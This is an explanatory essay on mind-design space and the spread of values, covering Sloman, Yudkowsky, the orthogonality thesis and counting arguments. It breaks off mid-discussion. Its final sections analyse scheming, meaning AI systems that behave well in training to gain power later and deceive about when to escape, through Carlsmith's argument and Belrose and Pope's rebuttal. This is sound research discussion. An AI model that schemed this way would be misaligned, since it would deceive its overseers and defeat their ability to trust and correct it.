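# The range of possible minds and how far their values spread

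## What it means to ask how far minds and their values could vary

Humans have one kind of mind, and other animals have other kinds. Engineers build programs that hold conversations, and many more kinds of mind could exist than ever have. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have asked how much the values of all these would differ. A mind's values are the things it cares about for their own sake and uses to rank outcomes, as distinct from its skills and beliefs. People differ in their values, but how large those differences look depends on what they are compared with.

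Two people who disagree about euthanasia can still follow each other's reasons. One wants the law to let doctors end the lives of dying patients who ask for it, and the other wants this to remain a crime. They probably agree that pain is bad, that killing is a grave matter and that a patient's wishes count, but weigh these things differently. Or they may weigh them the same way and disagree only about whether greedy relatives would put pressure on old people.

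Some wasps paralyse a caterpillar and lay an egg on it, and the larva then eats the caterpillar alive. It is not clear that the wasp has any values. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1996) presumed that insects are purely reactive systems, in which a response follows as soon as its trigger occurs, unless another reaction blocks it. If he was right, the wasp acts as though its offspring mattered to it, but it never considers several possible actions, compares them and picks one.

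A chatbot, by contrast, will discuss euthanasia with either person for as long as they like, and can defend either side on request. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2025) nevertheless called such programs more exotic than the bee, the octopus or the cat. Those animals have bodies and share a biological heritage with us, while the chatbot resembles us mainly in its command of language. Shanahan was describing chatbots of early 2024 without tools or memory between conversations, and he conceded that his map of minds would not withstand close philosophical scrutiny. Its two axes are human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, neither of which measures values, so a program could be very strange in how it works and still rank outcomes much as its users do.

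### The space of possible minds

The usual framework for such comparisons goes back to Sloman's 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. As the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) summarises it in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to stop dividing the world into things with minds and things without, and to study the similarities and differences among many systems. They would survey what different minds can do and look for the kinds of internal organisation that explain those abilities. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, lists what the space includes: the minds that arose on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, those that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every AI that anyone might build. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, extends the search to plants and bacteria, and argues against treating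 the human mind as the standard for all others.

Sloman denied that this space is a single scale with stones at one end and people at the other. A newborn deer can run with the herd while a newborn human can do almost nothing, yet the human will later do things that no deer can, so no single ordering captures the difference between them. The space also contains jumps. A system can get faster at what it does by small degrees, but Sloman counted it as a jump when a system gains a notation that lets it nest one symbolic structure inside another without limit. He also gave the step from reacting to planning as an example, although he later wrote that many intermediate designs lie between the two. In such a space, a small change to a design may leave a mind's values alone or alter them greatly, and nobody can tell which from the size of the change.

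By the 1990s Sloman was distinguishing design space, which contains the ways of building a behaving system, from niche space, which contains the sets of requirements a system might have to meet, such as finding food while avoiding predators. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, covers only a tiny part of niche space, and a machine that passed it easily might be unable to learn to fly an airliner. Several designs can meet the same requirements, each with its own drawbacks, and Sloman thought it silly to argue over which criterion of performance is the right one.

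On his account, a human-like design includes parts that generate motives, assess them and select among them. Its niche helps determine which motives it has. These need not serve the creature itself, because genes may spread best if their carriers sometimes act in ways that are irrational from the carriers' own point of view. Predicting what an unfamiliar mind will care about therefore requires knowing what it had to cope with, as well as how it works.

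Sloman also asked which routes through design space are possible. A frog's egg can become a tadpole and then a frog, but he suspected that no treatment could turn it into a giraffe. He did not know whether evolution could get from frogs to giraffes over many generations. It might be possible to grow an adult human brain but impossible to assemble one from parts. His examples suggest a distinction that matters throughout this report. *Mind-design space* is the set of all possible designs for a mind, whether or not anything would ever produce them. *Reachable minds* are those that some actual process, such as evolution, upbringing, enhancement or AI training, is likely to produce.

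### Three claims about the spread of values

Discussions of the subject often run together three claims:

1. Human values fill a small part of mind-design space.
2. The minds that actual processes are likely to produce lie far from the human part.
3. Minds that start close together drift apart in their values when they change.

None of these implies either of the others. If developers trained every AI on human writing and always ended up with systems that want roughly what people want, human values could still occupy a tiny part of mind-design space, even though every AI that anyone built fell within that part. If most AI systems turned out thoroughly alien and each kept the values it began with, their values would be far from ours without having drifted. Two sisters can grow bitterly apart while both stay within the range of ordinary human values.

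Observation helps least in judging how much of the space of possible minds is human, because the claim covers designs that nobody will ever build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew all human beings as a tiny dot inside a sphere of minds in general, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Support for such a picture comes from arguments and from examples showing that some odd design is coherent. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman (2010) described a disembodied mathematician that cares only about finding and proving interesting conjectures. It grows anxious when a proof begins to look flawed, feels delight when it solves a hard problem, and never has a toothache. Sloman saw nothing inconsistent in this design, and reported that he had nearly become such a system for a week or two as an undergraduate. He also held that the space of artificial designs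 is larger than the biological one, since fewer constraints apply to it. An example like this shows that the space includes a certain kind of mind, but not how much of the space is human. Calling the human part "small" has no meaning without a measure, which is a rule that gives each region its weight.

Evidence about which minds are likely to exist comes from studying the processes that make them, through what evolution has produced so far and what researchers find when they test trained AI systems. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect less variety than mind-design space allows. Intelligent systems may all face a shared set of problems with few workable solutions, so agents with different materials and histories would arrive at similar behaviour and internal representations. AI models of different architectures, some trained on text alone and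 some on video as well, do appear to converge in how they represent things internally. The paper presents the general idea as speculation, and the idea concerns intelligence rather than values. Convergence in how minds represent the world would narrow the range of reachable minds in one respect but leave their values open, just as two chess players can see the same threats on the board and want opposite results.

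Drift is the easiest of the three to observe, since it only requires observing the same minds twice. Psychologists interview the same people years apart. Experimenters give volunteers a drug or put them under stress, neurologists examine patients after brain injury, and AI researchers retrain a model and question it again. Most of these changes are modest, though brain injuries cause large, mostly destructive ones. Nobody has followed a group of greatly enhanced people, so any statement about them is an extrapolation.

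Sloman proposed a test for theories of the human mind that illustrates how much minds of a single design might diverge. Philosophers disagree about whether qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are real and need a scientific explanation or are a confusion. Sloman asked for one starting design that could develop either way, so that the same robot might end up agreeing with Thomas Nagel, who takes the felt side of experience seriously, or with Daniel Dennett, who thought such talk misguided. He wrote that no proposed design came close. The two people who disagree about euthanasia are a similar case, since they are adults of the same species with opposed convictions. But Sloman's philosophers differ in their beliefs and standards of evidence, and he left most of the work on motivation for later. His test shows that a theory of minds must allow for divergence, but not how far values can diverge.

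### Values, judgements and behaviour

Researchers cannot inspect values directly, so they record what people do, what people say matters to them, or what people say about particular cases. These kinds of evidence can conflict. A *moral judgement* is a verdict on a particular act or case, and it can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone who supported euthanasia may turn against it after reading that relatives had pressed patients into asking for it, even though she still cares about the same things. Behaviour, the only evidence available for the wasp, is even further removed from values. A nurse may think an order is wrong and still carry it out because he is afraid for his job.

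Much of the laboratory evidence on moral judgement comes from *sacrificial dilemmas*, which ask whether to harm one person in order to save several. In a well-known version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists call the answer "push him" *utilitarian*, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare. They call the refusal *deontological*, after theories that hold some acts to be wrong even when they would do more good than harm. These labels describe only the answers, so a person who would push may never have accepted the utilitarian theory, and may simply mind less than others do about harming the man. If a drug raises the share of utilitarian answers, it has changed some judgements, but showing that it changed a value requires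 further evidence.

### Two kinds of stability

A group's values can be stable over time in one sense and unstable in another. Suppose five people rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10, and do so again twenty years later. The table gives their first ratings and three invented outcomes.

| | First rating | Later, if everyone shifts | Later, if people swap places | Later, if people fan out |
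|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bill | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Dan | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Eve | 6 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with first rating | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest minus lowest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

When everyone shifts, the average rises from 4 to 6. This is *mean-level change*, a shift in the average importance a group gives to a value. Ann still cares least about tradition and Eve still cares most, so *rank-order stability*, the extent to which people keep their places relative to one another, is perfect. Psychologists usually report it as the correlation between ratings at the two dates, which is 1 here because each person's first rating exactly predicts the later one. When people swap places, the average stays at 4 and the correlation falls to 0. A survey that reported only averages would show no change, although four of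 the five people had changed their ratings.

The last column matters most for the claim about drift. The average and the order are unchanged, and the correlation is again 1, but Ann and Eve are twice as far apart as before. *Dispersion*, the distance between the values of the minds in a group, has grown. People can therefore drift steadily apart even when two surveys are highly correlated, so a study has to report the spread at both dates to settle whether they have.

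### How a language model gets its character

The AI systems whose values researchers have measured are mostly language models, which developers train in two stages. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Shanahan explains that it computes each token separately, taking account of the conversation so far. In *pretraining*, developers run a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, through the network and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a racist tirade equally well and has no settled opinions of its own. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant with a set character. Developers first train it on sample conversations like those they want it to have. Then they let it produce answers, have people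 or other models score them, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Pretraining thus ties the model to human writing, while post-training lets one company decide which of many possible characters users meet. The other characters don't disappear entirely, and Shanahan observes that a suitable prompt can still get a chatbot to adopt an endless variety of personas. A questionnaire given to a chatbot may therefore measure the model, or only the character it is playing at the time.

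## The argument that human minds are a small region of the possible ones

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky drew humanity as a dot inside several nested regions. The first region around the dot holds transhuman minds, which might be much cleverer than ours but would still be recognisably people. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning anything that a transhuman might grow up into. Both regions lie within a sphere of minds in general, which also includes some possible AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits in a larger space of optimisation processes, where Yudkowsky placed natural selection because it produces eyes and wings without having a mind.

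He drew the map to show what is wrong with asking what "AIs" will be like. People form a natural class because they share one brain architecture. "AI" is more like a word for everything that isn't a duck, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, whose cells use the same ancient molecular machine as ours. One reader objected that shared parts prove little, since almost every English text contains the word "the", yet an English novel is more like a Russian novel than like an English menu. The objection applies to values too, because knowing which parts two minds share isn't enough to know whether they want the same things.

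The map also supports a logical argument. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with numbers. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2 to the power of a billion possible designs, a number about 300 million digits long. Having so many designs makes it harder for a claim about every mind to be true, such as "every intelligent being would want to survive", because a single exception makes it false, and easier for a claim about at least one mind to be true, such as "some intelligent being could care only about counting sand", because a single example is enough.

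The huge number of possible minds makes universal claims about them seem easier to refute than they are. Each design is not an independent chance for such a claim to fail, and however many designs there are, none will remember more than its memory can hold. Claims that some possible mind has a given property are easy to satisfy, but they can support opposite conclusions. If some possible mind delights in torture, another is devoted to human happiness. Arbital concedes that one may still ask which properties most minds have, and claims about all minds or about some mind don't answer that question.

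### Why human minds share their machinery

The reason for drawing humanity as a dot comes from genetics. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) defends the psychic unity of humankind, the idea that all people share one set of complex mental mechanisms. Like a liver or a womb, such a mechanism needs many genes working together, often hundreds or thousands. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If only some people carried the genes for a mechanism, reproduction would keep breaking up the set, and hardly anyone would inherit all of it.

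Yudkowsky's essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives the example of a mechanism that needs six genes, each independently present in a tenth of the population. Only one individual in a million would have all six, so natural selection has almost no working mechanisms to favour. Complex machinery must instead accumulate gene by gene, and each gene must become nearly universal before the next one that depends on it brings much benefit. A commenter pointed out that "nearly universal" is too strict. If a fifth of the population has the first gene, the second can still spread so long as it does no harm on its own, though its advantage is only a fifth of what it would be if everyone had the first. This loosens the rule more for pairs of genes than for machinery that needs hundreds.

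The sexes are the obvious exception, and they show how a species can contain two designs. Men and women carry nearly all the same genes, including those for building the other sex's organs, and a single gene on the Y chromosome switches between the two programmes. In alligators, the temperature of the egg is the switch. Tooby and Cosmides could not rule out similar genetic switches between types of personality, but expected them to be rare. An animal whose genes fixed its aggression at conception would stay aggressive even in places where aggression gets it killed, so an animal does better if it can adjust to its circumstances.

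Most inherited differences between minds should then be differences of degree. If everyone has a mechanism that governs aggression but people inherit different thresholds for triggering it, some will become aggressive more easily than others, but nobody will have a different kind of aggression. Tooby and Cosmides compared human genetic variety to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. A termite that eats the wooden house can't live in the others, but the rooms are the same in all three. They thought parasites had driven much of this variety, since a germ adapted to one person's proteins has to adapt again to a neighbour's.

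Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the same point by comparing two brains. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but someone who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, added in a footnote that differences which look small can have profound effects on how a thing works. This matters a good deal for values, since a shorter temper can decide whether a man spends his life in prison. Shared mechanisms also respond to circumstances, and Tooby and Cosmides expected one human nature to produce different characters in different surroundings. If all children are equipped to learn from their elders what to revere, they may grow up revering quite different things.

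Psychic unity also shows only how similar human minds are to one another, not how far they are from other possible minds. Evidence that other kinds of mind want different things has to come from elsewhere. Tooby and Cosmides offer a little in passing when they note that the smell of excrement repels us and attracts dung flies. An animal's mechanisms, rather than any law of physics, link the smell to the response, and in principle a mechanism could link any stimulus to any response.

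### Counting minds as programs

Yampolskiy tried to show mathematically that the space of possible minds is vast. If minds are physical, he reasoned, an accurate enough simulation of a mind is also a mind, so software can represent every possible mind. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a whole number, so the possible minds correspond to a subset of the whole numbers. This subset is infinite because a mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and given the favourite N + 1, and each repetition produces a new mind. The set is *countably* infinite, meaning that its members could be listed as a first, a second and so on, although no general procedure can decide whether a given number encodes a mind. Some 100 billion people have ever lived, and Yampolskiy calls them a "small constant size subset" of this infinite set.

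The proof is sound if minds are programs, but it shows very little about values. All the minds it produces are alike except for their favourite number. If the original loves its children and hates cruelty, so do the infinitely many others. In a second proof, Yampolskiy adds a delay after each step of a program, one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the next, and so on, which gives infinitely many designs that differ only in speed. The same method applied to an *emulation*, a software copy of a particular human brain, would give infinitely many possible minds with exactly that person's values, so human values would also occupy an infinite part of mind-design space.

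The fraction of an infinite set of minds that is human depends on how the minds are weighted. Suppose the only possible minds are slowed-down copies of a human nurse and of a machine that counts sand, with infinitely many of each. If a list alternates between them, about half of any long stretch is human. If it puts nine sand-counters after every nurse, about a tenth is, even though both lists contain every mind exactly once. Giving each mind the same probability fails too, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Any positive number added infinitely many times exceeds 1, and zero added infinitely many times is still zero.

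Yudkowsky kept the number of possible minds finite by considering only those that a trillion bits can specify. One could then give every trillion-bit string equal weight, following what philosophers call the principle of indifference. But a design that needs only a million bits would be counted an astronomical number of times, once for each way of filling the unused bits, while a design that needs all trillion would be counted once. A design's weight would therefore depend largely on how many bits it leaves unused. Neither Yudkowsky nor Yampolskiy argued for a particular measure.

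### What evolution might have produced instead

Darwin (1871) made an older version of the argument, which doesn't rely on counting, in *The Descent of Man*. He did not believe that every social animal that became as intelligent as humans would acquire our moral sense. Many animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and he thought their sense of right and wrong might vary in the same way. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

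Darwin's bees are more like us than anything in the outer parts of Yudkowsky's sphere. They have families, and a conscience that tells them what they owe to the hive. Their values may not differ from ours. If they kill their brothers because the hive can't feed idle males through the winter, they may weigh the common good much as we do and reach a different moral judgement because their circumstances differ. If they would still think it a duty with food to spare, their values do differ from ours. Darwin's example doesn't settle which is the case, and there are no intelligent hive insects to study.

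In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the moral philosopher Sharon Street used the same kind of contingency to argue against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has heavily shaped what people value, and if we had evolved more like lions or social insects, we would have valued other things. If realists say that selection had nothing to do with the moral truth, they must treat any match between our values and that truth as a coincidence. If they say that selection led our ancestors towards the truth, their explanation competes with a simpler one, that people who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was true. Street concluded that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. A realist can answer that survival usually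 is good, so selection for survival would have pushed our values roughly the right way without any coincidence. But that answer assumes a judgement about survival that selection would have given us whether or not it was true.

Evolution would still limit how much the minds it produces differ. Bostrom expected an intelligent alien to care about food, injury, predators or offspring. He thought one from a social species might also be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. He argued that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

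### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This matters because if intelligence brought certain goals with it, human minds could be a good guide to what very intelligent minds would want, even if they were a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point marks a possible agent. One such agent is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Another wants as many paperclips as possible.

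Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition the thesis is easy to believe, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the scoring in a strong chess program, it becomes equally good at finding ways to lose.

Bostrom drew further support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a mind could keep learning forever without acquiring a new purpose. But Bostrom did not want to depend on this. He argued that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He also suggested that a system might be too alien to have beliefs or desires in our sense. This is the weakest of his suggestions,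 since it is hard to see how a system could plan towards an end with nothing like a desire for it.

Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. On a Monday he will choose agony the next day over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but argued that such a man could still be highly intelligent, in the sense of being very good at arranging for his suffering to happen on Tuesdays.

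The orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence whatever goal one likes would be easy. *Arguing Orthogonality* defends a narrower claim, closer to engineering. Its published form first argues that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. It then argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any of a very broad range of goals. It argues the same for any superintelligence that people could produce, directly or through other machines.

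Even this is a claim about what people could build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending only the possibility of odd goals and then proceeding as though they had shown such goals to be likely. More recent statements of the orthogonality thesis are often careful about this distinction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. It concludes only that, before releasing such a system, nobody should be extremely confident that its goals are harmless. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the thesis to argue that intelligence does not include wisdom, because the thesis would be false if it did. Someone who believes that enough intelligence brings wisdom will reject the thesis, so the argument is unlikely to convince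 anyone who doesn't already agree with its conclusion.

### Whether moral truth would draw minds together

*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that a large part of Bostrom's graph would be ruled out if there were objective moral truths that motivated anyone who fully understood them. If cruelty were wrong whatever anyone thinks, for example, and nobody could fully understand this without being moved by it, a mind that kept getting more intelligent might be bound to become kind. Bostrom had already answered that an agent might plan flawlessly and still lack the faculty needed to comprehend moral facts fully, just as Parfit's man lacks the normal concern about Tuesdays.

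In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to other critics, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that the objection requires three assumptions: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they are all true, but he admits that if they were, much of his own case for alien goals would collapse.

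Even then, intelligent minds might converge on something humans don't want. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which morality turns out to require maximizing pleasure. A machine that discovered and acted on this would have reason to rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Very intelligent minds would then have nearly identical values, but ours would be different.

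Häggström also describes possibilities between a single destination and complete freedom. He credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing a mind's goal as moving through a space of goals while the mind reflects on it. The goal could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place under a strong enough moral realism. It might also have a handful of places to settle, depending on where it started, or it might never settle. Bostrom's graph allows for a handful of such places because it shows which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist at a given moment, but doesn't show how long they last.

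### Two senses of intelligence

The critics Häggström was answering accept the thesis but deny that it shows AI to be a mortal danger. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) set out the usual argument in two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They hold that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. In the second it means only skill at reaching a given goal. People can think about their goals and revise them, they argue, and someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a strange way to live. An intellect far beyond ours in every respect should be able to do the same. A program that only plays superb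 Go has no information about anything beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how it would ever become a threat.

Häggström replied that a mind needs some standard by which to judge its goals. If a paperclip-maximiser wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal. His one exception is a case in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of them if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. The maximiser can also have ethical thoughts. It can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "fewer paperclips" to it, it may decide that both ideas are false.

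This reply works for a mind with one fixed goal that it knows exactly. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) observes that Bostrom's answers to his critics also rely on stable, overwhelming final goals, and Häggström concedes that assuming such goals is somewhat circular. A person, by contrast, has many goals, is unsure what some of them are, and can criticise her ambition in light of her friendships. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want, but it means that a mind built like ours might well give up the goal of making paperclips after reflecting on it.

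However, the thesis requires only that one mind with a fixed goal be possible at each point on the graph. Müller and Cannon themselves describe AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that cannot revise its goal, however well it pursues it. Their objection is therefore relevant to the danger from AI and to which minds would keep odd goals after thinking about them, but it does not refute the claim that very capable minds could value things no human would.

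### Goals that some minds cannot hold

Bostrom's "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system, such as a thermostat, may not have enough memory to hold goals as complicated as a person's. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long. Reflection can also change coherent goals. Bostrom noted that an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others would trust it, or might discard part of its values that took a lot of resources to store and rarely made a difference. These cases rule out some combinations of intelligence and goals and make others unstable, but they leave most combinations unaffected.

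In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) makes a broader challenge, arguing that a mind can't be intelligent in the real world and get its values separately from its intelligence. His reason is the *frame problem*, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts and possible actions matter to a task. No physical computer could work through all of them and score the results, so a mind needs values to direct its attention from the start. Animals got theirs from natural selection, which favoured those that spat out bitter berries before the poison could kill them. Language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they train on, and Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

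Part of the disagreement is about words. Heylighen counts any systematic preference for some options over others as a value, including a sense of what is worth attending to, whereas Bostrom was writing about final goals. A machine that wanted only to count sand would need a sense of relevance, but one suited to counting sand. The frame problem shows that a working mind must have many built-in preferences, but it gives no reason why these should resemble ours. Heylighen's argument about language models is more persuasive because it rests on how developers make them, but it concerns reachable minds and doesn't change Bostrom's graph of possible ones.

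## Whether counting possible minds tells us what actual minds will value

If almost any goal can go with great intelligence, many possible minds want things that people would find pointless or horrible. That doesn't show that the next very capable mind anyone builds will probably want such things. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the essayist Gyges finds this inference throughout Yudkowsky's work. In 2013, for example, Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence with a randomly generated *utility function* (a numerical ranking of outcomes that summarises consistent preferences) would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Nobody generates utility functions at random, though he may be right about a machine that had one.

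Gyges compares the step from counting possible minds to predicting what actual minds will value to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids, note that hardly any work, and conclude that no working protein could have arisen without a designer. This treats evolution as if it picked each protein in a single draw. Gyges likens it to denying that anyone can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The essay is polemical. The count itself needs a justification, but refuting it would not refute everything Yudkowsky believes about AI, because he has also argued from how training works.

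### Indifference and the random chord

To get from a number of possibilities to a probability, people usually rely on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails if we list the possibilities more finely, as all the angles at which a die could in principle come to rest, because dice would regularly balance on their corners if every angle were equally likely. It also fails if we list the possibilities more coarsely. If the only two are that the next AI will want what humans want and that it won't, the principle gives each a probability of one half, and it would do the same for any other claim and its negation.

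The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised a problem in which no list of possibilities is obviously the right one. He asked how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on that circle.

- Pick two points on the circle at random and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
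- Pick a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a smaller circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

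All three calculations are correct. Each describes a different way to draw a random chord, and the answer depends on which way is used. Similarly, the probability that a random mind wants something is undefined until someone specifies how the mind is chosen.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it only to the facts that explain the others. If one thing causes another, he would assign equal probability to each possible cause and calculate the probabilities of the effects from those. For minds, this would mean starting with whatever produces their values, such as genes or training, rather than with a list of possible values.

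The chance that a mind has human values depends on the process that makes it, even if the set of possible value systems stays the same. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 yes-or-no choices fix a mind's whole value system, and that exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is the human one. If the process flips a coin for every choice, the chance of human values is about one in a million. If it copies 18 of the choices from humans and flips a coin for the other two, the chance is one in four.

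The copying need not be perfect. If each of the 18 choices has a 99% chance of being copied correctly, the overall chance falls only from 25% to about 21%. But a process that always sets even one choice the wrong way does worse than coin-flipping, because it never produces human values. Nobody knows how many choices real values involve or how many of them a given process copies, and we can't learn anything about the copying from the size of the space.

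### Carlsmith's counting argument

The most careful version of the argument, in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), concerns the narrower question of whether training might produce *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training because they expect this to bring them power later. Suppose that developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting gold coins. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or lasting happiness, since any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins now and gain power later. Many more goals are compatible with scheming than with scoring well honestly, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

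Carlsmith does not put much weight on this strict version. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. He also grants that goals, like minds, need a measure rather than a literal count. Even a huge imbalance might be easy to overcome. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every honest one. If each step of training halved the number of candidates, 100 steps would cancel the imbalance. Carlsmith understands that a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

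That calculation assumes that training can select between the candidates. A schemer that collects every coin gets the same reward as an honest system, so training would have to favour honesty for some other reason. Carlsmith's main hope is that schemers waste effort, because they have to keep working out whether and when to deceive.

He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming and still score well, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial probability. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner when his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The count is a poor guide if we know Bob much prefers Mexican food, but if we know nothing about his tastes, it seems wrong to ignore the count altogether.

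### The argument that networks should always overfit

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against both versions by using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. A neural network *overfits* when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can give almost any output for them. By the same reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so training should nearly always produce one.

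Belrose and Pope applied this to an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Requiring the right answer to all of these removes only about 4,267 of those digits, and almost all of the remaining assignments give wrong answers to nearly all the other pairs. Yet networks trained this way often add new pairs correctly. Wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually do better on new examples.

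Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks (the adjustable numbers inside them) were often close to those of networks that did well on new examples. Ordinary training nevertheless avoided the bad networks and produced one that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

Belrose and Pope concluded that counting arguments are unsound for neural networks, and put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect scheming, but doesn't by itself justify such a low figure. Their other reasons include that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. Experiments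 are needed to find out whether that tendency would prevent scheming in very capable systems.

Carlsmith agreed that his way of reasoning would have led him to expect overfitting before anyone had checked, but he didn't think this would have been foolish. If a town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, counting suggests that Bob spent the afternoon at a cinema rather than golfing. If he actually went golfing, that one wrong guess doesn't justify confidence that he avoided the town's thousand Chinese restaurants in the evening. Carlsmith also asked what would replace indifference in ordinary cases. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer, it seems reasonable to give any particular resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody chose the murderer at random.

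He is right that ignorance can justify taking a possibility seriously. But his examples have natural units to count. A town has a definite number of residents, whereas the single goal of making paperclips becomes a thousand goals if we distinguish a thousand shades of paperclip. The hazy argument can therefore support keeping scheming on the list of possibilities, but it can't supply even a rough figure such as "substantial".

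The overfitting parallel shows that training can favour a rare kind of function very strongly, but not that it favours honest goals. As Carlsmith pointed out, a schemer pursues the same goal on new examples as on old ones, so it may do well on both.

### Giving simple programs more weight

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions, because many programs can compute the same function. When all programs have the same fixed length, a short program counts once for every way of filling the bits it leaves unused, as with Yudkowsky's trillion-bit designs. Programs that draw a straight line therefore far outnumber those that memorise each point.

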